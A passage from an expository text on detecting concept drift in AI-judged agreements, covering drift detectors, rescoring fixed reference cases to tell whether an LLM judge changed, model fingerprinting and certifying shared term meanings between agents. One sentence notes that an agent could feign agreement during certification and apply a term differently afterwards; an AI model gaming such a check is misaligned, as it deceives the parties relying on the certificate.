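If the parties recorded their baseline only in March, a comparison will show drift every December and none in January. They would do better to compare each December with several earlier ones, because with only one they can't tell a seasonal pattern from a bad year. Webb and colleagues also point out that some cycles start on a fixed date and others, such as winter weather, do not. The parties can therefore set dates in a rule about Christmas staff, but should make a rule about snow depend on the weather.

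A judge that constantly relearns from recent cases would still be too trusting in early December and too suspicious in early January. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* notes that a method that discounts old data only by age treats a returning concept as new.

A recurring exception can also be dangerous. If B holds a naval exercise every spring, A's patrols may learn to ignore close approaches and targeting radar in those weeks, which gives B a good time to attack. The pledge could exempt only exercises that stay within the dates and area B announced in advance.

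### One bad day

A blip is a short run of cases that follow a different concept, as when an online shop holds a one-day sale. A single odd case is an outlier, not a blip. Webb and colleagues' formula for a blip doesn't quite match their description, because it limits only the time between one stable concept and the next, as their formula for abrupt drift does. To capture a short-lived concept, the formula would have to limit the time from the end of the stable concept before it to the start of the one after it.

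Designers often make learning systems ignore blips, since a model that adapts to one may be wrong the next day. The parties to an agreement can't ignore them, because the verdicts from that day remain in force. Suppose an outage forces the provider to use a small backup model for a day, and this model rejects all 200 parcels that have only a photo. The usual model returns the next morning, and a monthly check on reference cases finds nothing. The parties need a record of which model judged each parcel so that they can judge those 200 again.

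Rejudging works only if the judge caused the anomaly. If a flood stopped deliveries and couriers uploaded the previous day's photos, the usual judge would give the same wrong verdicts again, so the parties would have to phone the buyers instead.

A one-day anomaly does the most harm to the non-aggression pledge, since a single false verdict of "hostile act" releases A from it. Lonkar warns that restoring an earlier configuration can't reverse actions already taken outside the system. The pledge could therefore lapse only if both the version from signing and a human officer with fresh evidence confirm the verdict 48 hours later. A would keep its right to defend itself against an attack during those 48 hours.

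## Detecting drift from the stream of cases

Changes such as couriers growing careless or a provider replacing a model aren't always announced, so the parties may have to infer them from the cases they classify under their agreement. A drift detector is a procedure that raises an alarm when recent cases differ enough from earlier ones. Some detectors monitor how often the judge is wrong, which requires true labels, and others compare only the files. Two agents can also count how often they disagree, which requires neither true labels nor access to each other's models.

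### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After i cases, let pᵢ be the share of wrong verdicts so far. Its standard deviation is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

DDM stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from when their sum was lowest as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ and signals drift when the sum reaches pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ. The learner then retrains on the cases since the warning.

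Suppose the judge accepts every photo and every signature, and is wrong on 28 of the first 1,000 parcels. The couriers then grow careless, and it is wrong on 9 of every 100:

| Parcels so far | Wrong verdicts | pᵢ | sᵢ | pᵢ + sᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.80% | 0.52% | 3.32% | lowest value so far |
| 1,100 | 37 | 3.36% | 0.54% | 3.91% | warning (limit 3.84%) |
| 1,200 | 46 | 3.83% | 0.55% | 4.39% | drift (limit 4.37%) |

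By the time of the alarm, the buyer has paid for 18 missing parcels out of the last 200, about 12 more than it would have before the couriers became careless. The delay grows with the length of the stable period before the change, because pᵢ is an average over the whole history. If the couriers had been careful for 10,000 parcels instead of 1,000, DDM would have needed about 555 parcels from the careless period to detect drift.

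ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", addresses this by discarding old cases. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine how far back the detector looks. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries cutting it into an older part of length n₀ and a newer part of length n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Khan and Sadaoui give the bound as

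ε = √((1/2m) ln(4n/δ))

where n is the length of the whole window and δ limits the risk of a false alarm. The remaining term is defined by 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. (Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the guarantee needs half of that.)

With δ = 0.002 and a cut between the 1,000 careful and 200 careless parcels, ε is 21 percentage points. The actual difference is only 6.2 points, so ADWIN raises no alarm. With only 1,000 careful parcels, ε never falls below 9.6 points, however many careless ones follow. With 10,000 careful parcels, ADWIN would raise the alarm after about 2,900 careless ones. Common implementations use a tighter bound that accounts for how rare errors are, and react sooner.

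### When the error rate misleads

Even with a true label for every parcel, a rise in errors does not show that the judge should change. Hinder and colleagues prove that, given enough data and as long as the lowest achievable error stays the same, a trained model's error rises if and only if training a new one would help. If the cases become harder or easier, the lowest achievable error can change. The trained model's error can then change while the best model stays the same, or stay the same while the best model changes.

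The three changes to the same deliveries are examples of the first kind. In each, the judge's errors became more common, but accepting all photos and signatures was still the most accurate rule. DDM would eventually declare drift in all three cases, but its alarm would not distinguish the growth in the suburbs, which left photos as reliable as before, from the careless couriers and the fault at the depot, which made photos less reliable.

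Conversely, suppose photos become rare, at 3% of parcels, and so unreliable that only 40% of parcels with a photo arrive. A judge that still accepts everything is wrong on 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 2.8% of parcels, the same error rate as at signing. DDM therefore raises no alarm, although the better verdict on a parcel with a photo is now "not delivered".

Detectors of this type also ignore improvements. Iovine and colleagues argue that they should, because only a loss of accuracy calls for action. That makes sense for someone who maintains a spam filter, but a new model that makes fewer errors can still cost sellers payments they used to receive, and these detectors will not report the change.

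The alarm also depends on whose errors the detector monitors. Iovine and colleagues combined three detectors with three learners on one artificial stream with gradual drift. They scored each combination by dividing the average time between false alarms by the average detection delay, then multiplying by the share of drifts found. DDM had the highest score of the three detectors with one learner (29.6) and the lowest with another (1.1). Parties who have tuned a detector to one judge can't assume that it will work for the next, and a change of judge is one of the things they want to detect.

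### Comparing only the files

If true labels are missing, the parties can test whether recent files look like the old ones. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, using the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. Suppose the GPS position was within 10 metres of the door for 80% of 500 parcels in March and 68% of 500 in June, and this 12-point gap is the largest. For samples of this size, a gap above 8.6 points is significant at the 5% level, so this one counts as a change.

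Each feature tested adds another chance of a false alarm. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of features, which raises the limit to 11.6 points for 20 features and 12.3 for 50. With 50 features, the test would miss the change in GPS positions. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* discusses distances that compare all the features at once, such as the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to rearrange one sample into the other. These distances work better with many features, but the computing time grows steeply with sample size. To reduce it, the paper compares many small batches and averages the results.

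D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, labels the cases in its window "old" or "new" and trains a classifier to tell them apart, as Khan and Sadaoui explain. It measures how well the classifier separates them using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new case gets a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. D3 raises an alarm when the AUC reaches a threshold, such as 0.7.

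If the only feature is whether a parcel has a signature or just a photo, the best achievable AUC is 0.5 plus half the change in the share of photos. For the three changes to the deliveries, it works out as follows:

- When suburban customers raise the share of photos from 20% to 60%, the AUC is 0.70 and D3 raises an alarm.
- When the fault at the depot raises it to 23.8%, the AUC is 0.52.
- When the couriers grow careless and the share stays at 20%, the AUC is 0.50.

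D3 therefore reports the one change that leaves the meaning of a photo intact and misses the two that don't.

Tuning cannot fix the third case, because a detector that receives only files can respond only to their distribution. If P(X) stays the same, the detector raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, even if P(Y|X) falls from 90% to 60%, or to zero.

According to Barboza and colleagues, a change in the process that produces the label leaves P(X) unchanged if the label causes none of the features. For instance, redefining "delivered" to exclude lockers does not alter the files of parcels that couriers have already left there. If the label does cause some features, P(X) may change too. Hostile intent affects how a boat manoeuvres, so if a crisis makes captains more likely to attack than similar crises used to, the radar tracks may look different.

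In practice, detectors can also miss changes that are visible in the files. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested ABCD(X), a detector that uses only features, and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of drifts found (recall). ABCD(X) scored 0.98 when the researchers suddenly shuffled the order of the features and, as the theory predicts, 0.0 when they relabelled one class and left the features alone. But it scored only 0.02 when they removed every case in which one feature was above its median, even though this changed only the features.

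### What two agents can monitor

Parties to an agreement rarely have a prompt and true label for every case. For example, if a buyer has 30 days to report a missing parcel and the seller ships 100 parcels a day, the 200 labelled parcels that DDM needed become available only after 32 days. By then, the seller has shipped 3,200 parcels under the new conditions, and about 288 of them are missing.

Labels may also exist only for disputed cases, because nobody pays an arbitrator to examine a parcel on which the agents agree. With 13 disputes per thousand parcels, collecting 30 labels takes more than 2,000 parcels, and those labels are a biased sample. A faked photo that both agents accept never gets a label. For some encounters at sea, nobody will ever learn what the other captain intended. And if the contract makes the evaluator's verdict conclusive, the evaluator's error rate is zero by definition,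 so no error-based detector can detect the evaluator's mistakes.

The agents can observe their own disagreements immediately and without extra work, and DDM can monitor these just as it monitors errors. When unattended parcels became common, disputes rose from 1.3% to 12.4%. With a history of 1,000 parcels, DDM would have declared drift after only about 60 more.

The disagreement rate says something about errors too. When two agents give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If d is the disagreement rate, b the share of cases on which both are wrong, and e the error rate of each agent, then

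e(A) + e(B) = d + 2b

A disagreement rate of 12.4% means that at least one agent is wrong on at least 6.2% of parcels. It doesn't show which one, or that either agent has changed. In that example, only the mix of parcels had changed.

A flat disagreement rate proves much less, because it leaves b unknown. If both agents accept every photo, the careless couriers raise b from 2.8% to 8.8% while d stays at zero. If two frozen judges each treat identical files the same way, their disagreement rate depends only on the mix of files. Like D3, it therefore can't reveal real drift that leaves the mix unchanged. It also misses joint drift, and it can stay flat when disagreement rises on one kind of case and falls on another.

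| What changes | Error rate (DDM, ADWIN) | Files (two-sample test, D3) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift with the same mix of files | alarm if errors rise | no change | no change if both judges are frozen |
| Covariate shift | alarm if hard cases become common | alarm if the shift is large enough | rises if disputed kinds become common |
| Label shift | alarm if the class with more errors becomes common | alarm if the files change enough | may rise or fall with the mix of files |
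| One agent's model | alarm if that agent's errors rise | no change | usually changes |
| Both agents' models, in the same way | alarm if errors rise | no change | no change |

No column covers every row, and the last row is the hardest to cover because only true labels help. The parties can get some by phoning the buyers of a random sample of parcels, including undisputed ones. At 100 parcels a day, a 5% sample would take 40 days to produce 200 labels, but these would be representative, unlike the arbitrator's rulings.

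### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that the question has no well-defined answer. A detector compares one stretch of cases with another, and the choice of stretches partly determines the result. In their example, the average of a measurement rises in steps from 0 to about 10. The averages of the two halves of the record differ by about 5. A cut near one end gives a good estimate of the distribution at that end and a poor estimate of the distribution at the other.

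The same happens if couriers grow steadily more careless over a year and the reliability of photos falls from 90% to 60%. The second half of the year is 15 points worse than the first. The last month is 27.5 points worse than the first month, but only 2.5 points worse than the month before it. All three figures are correct, so a buyer and a seller could each easily pick the one that favours their side.

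Gower-Winter and colleagues add that people usually can't check whether an alarm was right, because real data do not come with a record of when the process changed. Better predictions, which researchers often cite as evidence that a detector works, may come simply from frequent retraining, even if the alarms that trigger it have nothing to do with drift. Khan and Sadaoui's results illustrate how hard it is to judge detectors by a model's predictions. With the same type of decision tree, their six window-based detectors had average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.61 on artificial streams with abrupt drift, and 0.59 to 0.60 on those with gradual drift.

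To find out whether detectors are worth having, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on eleven streams of real or partly real data, including electricity prices, weather records and insect sensors. Some methods reset a simple model, either naive Bayes or a single decision tree, whenever a detector raised an alarm. Others ignored drift and retrained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, at fixed intervals. They ranked the methods by accuracy:

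| Method | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest, with built-in detectors | 2 |
| Random forest retrained on all past cases | 3 |
| Random forest retrained on recent cases | 4 |
| Simple model reset after an alarm | 9 to 16 |
| Simple model reset at fixed intervals | 12 or 13 |
| Random forest trained once | 14 |

The Adaptive Random Forest had the advantage of learning after every case. When Gower-Winter and colleagues let it learn only as often as the other forests, one of the two forests that ignored drift came first on each of the eleven streams. The forest that never discarded anything came first on eight of them.

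This shows convincingly that regular retraining of a good model can replace a detector. It is weaker evidence that detectors don't work, because most of the gap in the table is between forests and simple models. Among the decision trees, every detector ranked better than resetting at fixed intervals. With naive Bayes, only some did. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than awareness of drift, and that detection has a purpose, but the wrong one.

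### Testing detectors on known drifts

The best answer to the complaint that nobody can verify an alarm is to create drift at a known moment. *Framework* shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then altered the cases after a random point. It repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, with 14 detectors. Because the point of change was known, it could check whether each detector found the change within a set number of cases.

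That answers the objection in principle, but the detectors score poorly. For a sudden relabelling of one class, which is pure real drift, the best detector was SEED, a relative of ADWIN, with an average F1 of 0.37. ADWIN scored 0.16 and DDM 0.09. When the relabelling was gradual, SEED still had a recall of 59%, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. Another detector, GMA, found every drift, but it raised alarms so often that about 92% of them were false. If a contract reopened the terms at every alarm, the parties would mostly be renegotiating when no drift had occurred.

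Drift was easier to detect in these tests than in real life because every true label arrived immediately. But the learner kept training on the altered cases, which made detection harder because its errors could fall again before the detector reacted, whereas a frozen judge's errors would stay high.

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. To try to remove the learner's influence, they gave every detector the errors of the same simple learner, in nine configurations. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift, as in the *Framework* tests. But Page-Hinkley, which was among the worst in those tests even after tuning, was competitive overall in this benchmark. Which detector looks good evidently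 still depends on the learner, settings and scoring rules.

### Whether a verdict still stands

Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what a drift detector is for if retraining on all past data gives the best predictions. For the parties to an agreement, it has a use that the accuracy comparison doesn't measure. They can't retrain the judge every week without each other's consent, and they need to know whether a photo that counted as delivery in March should still count in June. They can't decide that just by finding a model that predicts arrivals slightly better.

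The argument about windows, however, is more serious for the parties than for an engineer maintaining a spam filter, who only gets a worse model by picking an unsuitable window. A buyer who can pick the window after seeing the data can find drift whenever renegotiating would be profitable. The parties should therefore agree at signing on the detector, the periods it compares and its alarm threshold.

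An alarm should start an investigation, not change any verdicts by itself. If disputes about photos rise, the parties can phone 100 randomly chosen buyers whose parcels had only a photo. The standard error would be 3 percentage points if photos are 90% reliable and about 5 if they are 60% reliable, so even this small sample would easily distinguish the two. If photos are as reliable as before, one of the judges may have changed. The parties can check this by running both judges on reference cases whose files stay the same.

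A similar inquiry is harder for the non-aggression pledge, because A can't rely on B's captains to answer honestly. A sudden rise in flagged encounters might come from more attacks, a new fishing season or an update to A's own software. None of the detectors distinguishes these causes, so an alarm should not count as evidence of a hostile act under the pledge.

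## Detecting drift with fixed reference cases and repeated certification

When disputes about photos rise, the parties can check whether a judge has changed by giving it files it has judged before. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this check into a continuous monitor with a known risk of false alarms. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) uses recent events instead of previously judged cases. Two agents classify the same events, and they may rely on a term only if they rarely contradict each other about it.

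### Rescoring the same cases

Li writes for companies that sell a product built on a language model and use a second model to score its answers. If the scores fall, these companies can't tell whether the product has got worse or the second model has become stricter. A seller whose parcels start to fail has the same problem.

Li's solution starts with a fixed set of cases that people have labelled before monitoring begins. After every few ordinary cases, the current judge rescores one case drawn at random from this set. Careless couriers and new suburban customers affect the ordinary parcels but not the fixed ones. If the judge's average score on the fixed set moves by more than chance would explain, the judge itself must have changed.

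For each rescored case, Li takes the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales it so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

g = (score − label + 1) / 2

The baseline q is the average of g for the original judge over the whole set. The average of g differs from q by half the change in the judge's average score, whatever labels people wrote, because the labels cancel out. Parties who have only the verdicts recorded at signing could therefore use those as labels and still detect a shift. Human labels would also show whether the judge has moved towards human opinion or away from it, which matters if one party wants to call the change a correction.

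### A bet that the judge has changed

Suppose people labelled every parcel in the reference set as delivered, and the original judge wrongly rejected 10% of them. An acceptance gives g = 0.5 and a rejection gives g = 0, so the baseline q is 0.45. Someone who suspects that the judge has become stricter starts with one euro and bets on each rescored parcel. The result multiplies the money by

1 + λ(q − g)

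where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, the money grows by 45% at each rejection and shrinks by 5% at each acceptance. While the judge is unchanged, the bet is fair:

0.10 × 1.45 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 1

If the judge now rejects 30% of these parcels, the money grows by an average of 10% per case and typically reaches 20 euros after about 40 cases.

In a fair game, the chance of turning one euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Li also bets that the judge has become more lenient, so the chance that either bet reaches 20 euros without a real change is at most 10%. A judge that scores five criteria needs ten bets, two per criterion, so Li raises the alarm threshold to 100 euros to keep the total risk at most 10%. The method sets each λ from earlier results, before the next result is known.

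The parties can check the betting test's result after every case and stop whenever they like. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look. Li tried repeating a test on a rolling window of recent cases after each new case, which the paper calls the industry default. In one set of experiments, this method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. A version of Page-Hinkley that Li had tuned on drift-free streams raised few false alarms, but it detected a real change of model in only 8% of runs.

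### None, system or judge

Li combines the reference cases with a second monitor, which raises an alarm when scores on ordinary cases fall. The two together give one of three answers:

- "None", if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- "Judge", if the reference cases raise an alarm, unless the ordinary cases did so more than W cases earlier.
- "System", if the ordinary cases raise an alarm and the reference cases don't follow within W cases.

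In Li's setting the "system" is the product, and in a delivery contract it would be the seller's deliveries. The waiting period W is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of ordinary cases, and the alarm for those may come before the alarm for the fixed reference cases. If the parties don't wait long enough, they blame the couriers for lower scores caused by an update to the judge's software.

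Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries of posts, with 1,498 rated items of each kind. Each run had 1,200 items, and the change came after the 300th. The judge had 200 reference cases and rescored one for every five ordinary items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised average scores by at most 0.07. The method detected this change in 60 of 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. Another of Li's tables gives 97% for the answers, probably because it excludes two alarms that came before the change. The median delay on the answers was 498 items, or about 100 rescored cases. With only 50 reference cases and one rescoring per 20 items, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

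It never attributed this change to the system. But Li points out that it could hardly have done so, because the newer judge was more lenient and the second monitor reacts only to falling scores.

In a better test, Li made the original judge's prompt stricter by telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work. In half of the 120 runs, Li also made the product worse. On the chatbot answers, the method returned "judge" in 91 of the 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items. With 300 items, it returned "judge" in 110 runs and wrongly identified the system alone as the cause in the other ten. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the longer wait eliminated the mistakes.

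The 110 correct answers include 53 runs in which the product had also got worse. Li's rule is designed to return "judge" in such cases, on the grounds that a changed judge makes the other alarm untrustworthy. For a buyer, a result of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out that the couriers got worse too, and the parties should rejudge the recent parcels with the old version of the judge before they accuse anyone. A result of "none" doesn't rule it out either. When only the product had got worse, the method detected the change in 41 of 60 runs on the answers, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in two.

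Using too few reference cases can put the blame on the wrong party, which can be worse than missing a change. With 50 reference cases and one rescoring per 20 items, Li's method attributed an artificial shift in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for the ordinary cases went off long before the alarm for the reference cases could. A buyer who controlled the number of reference cases could therefore make its own updates look like the seller's failures. The parties should agree at signing on the number of reference cases and how often to rescore them. One rescoring for every five parcels adds 20% to the judge's workload.

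The method also tests only the average, so it can miss changes that cancel out, such as verdicts that flip in opposite directions. This flaw matters more for verdicts than for product scores. For an agreed term, it would be better to bet on whether each verdict matches the one from signing, with odds that allow for the judge's normal inconsistency between runs. Li also notes that pooling all the reference cases makes it harder to detect a change confined to one topic, such as the judge's treatment of lockers.

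### A cheaper alarm

The parties may want to know whether a model has changed before they spend money on rejudging. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a hosted model a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and convert the answers into vectors. They repeat this every few hours and compare the two sets of vectors, using a sequential test like Li's to combine the evidence across checks. In their trials, the next check detected a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

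Leshin and colleagues monitored the same model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025. Nearly every check of one provider detected a change, while checks of the model creator's endpoint detected none. Another provider confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a hardware switch. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that its own single-token checks cost $0.14 a year.

These checks are useful as a signal to run the reference cases at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. The parties can't use them to determine whether "delivered" still means the same, because a switch of hardware may leave every verdict unchanged, and a model may answer the fixed prompts much as before but treat doorstep photos differently.

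### An audit before the new version takes over

Li's monitor looks for changes that nobody announced. If the provider announces an update, the parties can test the new version before it decides anything. Zhang and Yang, who distinguish updates that move a judge's scale from those that reorder cases or make them indistinguishable, propose an audit of about 200 calls. Both versions score a fixed set, and the parties ask three questions in order:

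| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell cases apart? | Over half the cases get the same score, or sound and flawed cases differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Does it rank cases in the same order? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a rerun | Rejudge the cases or keep the old version |
| Has the scale moved? | Pass/fail verdicts differ on more than 10% of cases | Adjust the pass mark |

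The order matters because adjusting the pass mark can't fix the first two problems. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention and wrote them into the audit after they had seen most of their data. They then applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models, and both times the result was a recommendation to adjust the scale. A larger test confirmed the diagnosis for one pair.

Their set has 48 research proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary. In later tests, about 24 proposals were enough for judges that still worked, provided the sample included both sound and flawed ones. But 62% of random samples of eight could not be used to compare sound proposals with flawed ones.

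Such a deliberately chosen set is good at revealing that something has changed but poor at measuring how much. Gemma's new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the fixed set, but only 0.11, and possibly zero, on the larger pool. A seller who saw only the first figure might have demanded a lower pass mark that most of its parcels didn't need. The fixed set can also understate a shift. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the fixed set and 0.73 on the pool, and the two versions gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on 12.5% of the fixed proposals but 33% of the others.

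Parties can avoid some of this error by weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in practice. Suppose half of the reference parcels are unattended, because those cause most of the disputes. A new judge disagrees with the old one on 1% of the parcels handed to a person and 20% of the unattended ones, so 10.5% of the reference verdicts change. But if only 2% of real parcels are unattended, the share of real verdicts that change is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%. If 30% are unattended, it is 6.7%. Weighting corrects only for differences that the parties thought to record. Based on Zhang and Yang's figures, also checking a random sample of recent cases seems worth the extra calls when a lot of money depends on the result.

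### Certifying a term between two agents

Schoenegger and colleagues are less interested in whether an agent has changed than in whether two agents now mean the same thing by a word. They take from the philosopher Quine the idea that one can identify a term's meaning for a speaker with the situations in which the speaker would accept it or reject it. Two agents don't need the same internal representation of "delivered". They need to give the same answers about the same parcels. For each term, the protocol works like this:

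1. The agents receive the same sample of events, each with a public identifier. For "delivered", these could be parcel files.
2. Each agent answers "assent", "dissent" or "neutral" for each event, and both answers go into a ledger that nobody can alter later.
3. The protocol counts the events on which both agents took a side. Call this number k. It also counts the contradictions among them, c, where one agent assented and the other dissented.
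4. It calculates an upper bound u on the true rate of contradiction. This is higher than the observed rate c/k, to allow for luck in the choice of events.
5. It calculates coverage, which is k divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side.
6. The term passes if u is no higher than a threshold τ and coverage is no lower than a minimum.
7. In decisions that require agreement, the agents use only the terms that passed.

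Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation. The guarantee depends on agents answering honestly, since an agent could pretend to agree during the test and apply the term differently afterwards.

Coverage needs more attention in a contract than in the paper. If one agent says "delivered" and the other abstains by saying "neutral", the protocol doesn't count this as a contradiction, and the minimum coverage in the paper's simulations was only 10%. Suppose two agents both classify 100 of 1,000 doorstep parcels and agree on all 100, while the seller's agent says "delivered" for the other 900 and the buyer's agent abstains. The term passes, but if payment requires the buyer's agent to assent, the seller is still waiting for payment on those 900 parcels. Parties should either demand much higher coverage or count an abstention that blocks payment as a contradiction.

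### How many comparisons are enough?

The protocol uses the Wilson bound. With p = c/k for the observed rate, it is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, z is 1.645, the value that Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, also use. If there are no contradictions, p is zero and the formula shrinks to

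u = z² / (k + z²)

With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass if there are no contradictions. With 51 comparisons, u is 2.706/53.706 = 5.04%, and with 52 it falls to 4.95%.

Two contradictions in 100 comparisons are not good enough. The observed rate is only 2%, but u is 5.86%. To pass with two contradictions, the agents need 118 comparisons:

| Contradictions | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Comparisons needed (exact bound) |
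|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 6.1% | 153 |

The third column shows a flaw in the guarantee. Schoenegger and colleagues state that, because of the properties of the Wilson bound, there is at least a 95% probability that a term that passes has a true contradiction rate no higher than the threshold. But if the true rate is 5%, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is 0.95⁵² = 6.9%. The chance is almost the same if the rate is just above 5%, so a term that should fail can have almost a 7% chance of passing, more than the 5% the guarantee implies.

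The Wilson bound is an approximation based on the bell curve, but contradictions are counted in whole numbers. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) explain in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that whole-number counts make the real confidence level of such methods rise and fall as the true rate changes. They add that for one-sided bounds, the distribution's skew can matter even more. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) shows that large samples don't fully solve the problem. Even with 2,000 observations, the nominal 95% two-sided Wilson interval has a real confidence level below 94% for some rates.

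The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact alternative, never falls short of the promised confidence level, as Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) explain in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Without contradictions, it requires 0.95ᵏ to be at most 5%, which means 59 comparisons. The "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/k, gives 60. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) compares this rule with Wilson's formula. Statisticians often prefer Wilson because the exact bound tends to be too cautious. Garthwaite and colleagues also find that Wilson's upper bound is mostly on the safe side when the true rate is low. Its flaw is therefore small, but the exact bound's guarantee is worth checking seven more parcels.

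### What a certificate doesn't guarantee

Even an exact bound only limits how often a bad term passes. The share of bad terms among those that pass also depends on how many bad ones the agents tested, so it doesn't follow that 95% of certified terms are sound. Suppose the agents test 100 terms, of which ten never produce a contradiction and 90 have a true contradiction rate of 6%. Each bad term has a 4% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. On average, 3.6 bad terms pass along with the ten good ones, so about a quarter of the certified terms are above the threshold.

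Repeated attempts weaken the certificate further. A term with a true rate of 5%, tested on a fresh sample of 52 parcels every month, has a 58% chance of passing at least once in a year. The rolling test has the same problem, except that repetition there produces false alarms rather than false passes. The ledger should record failed attempts, and parties who expect to test often could use a betting test like Li's instead.

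A test with a small sample can also reject good terms. If two agents contradict each other on 1% of parcels, they have a 41% chance of at least one contradiction in 52 comparisons, which is enough to fail at the 5% threshold.

Certificates for single words don't extend to phrases. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". Even when the words keep their separate meanings, disagreements about each one add up. For example, a contract might require a buyer to pay only for goods that are both delivered and undamaged. If the agents contradict each other on up to 5% of cases for each word, they may disagree about payment on up to 10%.

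### Less disagreement, fewer words

Schoenegger and colleagues first tested the protocol on simulated agents with six colour terms. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for certification and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. Random noise made 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| How the agents differ | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms | Terms certified, out of six |
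|---|---|---|---|
| Only by noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| At random on all terms | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Disagreement fell most in the last row, from 40.7% to 1.8%, because in 95 of the 100 runs no term passed and the agents had no terms left to use. That is the right result for agents that understand words at random, and a useful warning before anyone signs a contract. It is less useful to parties who are already halfway through one, since they can't stop using the word "delivered" while parcels are on the road. In the first row, the agents had identical policies, but the test was so cautious that on average two of their six terms still failed.

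In a small test on real language models, Schoenegger and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on 150 examples each, with different proportions of labels, so that they would apply six content-moderation terms differently. With the threshold set at 6% contradictions, only "benign" (0%) and "sensitive" (2%) passed. On 50 new events, disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% represents no more than two or three contradictions, and one more or one fewer would change it a lot. Limiting the agents to these two terms also removed "harmful" and "escalate", which moderators would find it hard to work without.

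### Recertification and renegotiation

A certificate becomes outdated if an agent or the events change. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore repeat the test at intervals on recent events and withdraw any term that no longer passes. In a simulation over 50 periods, they changed one agent's use of a term in period 10. When the agents kept the old list, disagreement on its terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With recertification, disagreement returned to about 2%, while the average list shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

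To recover a lost term, one agent adopts the other's interpretation and the two take the test again on fresh events. In the simulation, this brought the average back up to 4.0 terms. The agent that has given more verdicts counts as "entrenched", and the other adopts its interpretation. Schoenegger and colleagues call this a sketch, and it would be a bad rule for a contract. It favours an agent that decides readily over one that abstains when the evidence is weak. It may also favour the agent that has changed. Suppose the buyer's agent has more verdicts on record and an update makes it reject doorstep photos. The seller's agent would then have to adopt the new standard, even though it alone still applies the one from signing. The verdicts recorded at signing are a fairer reference.

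### Fixed and fresh cases together

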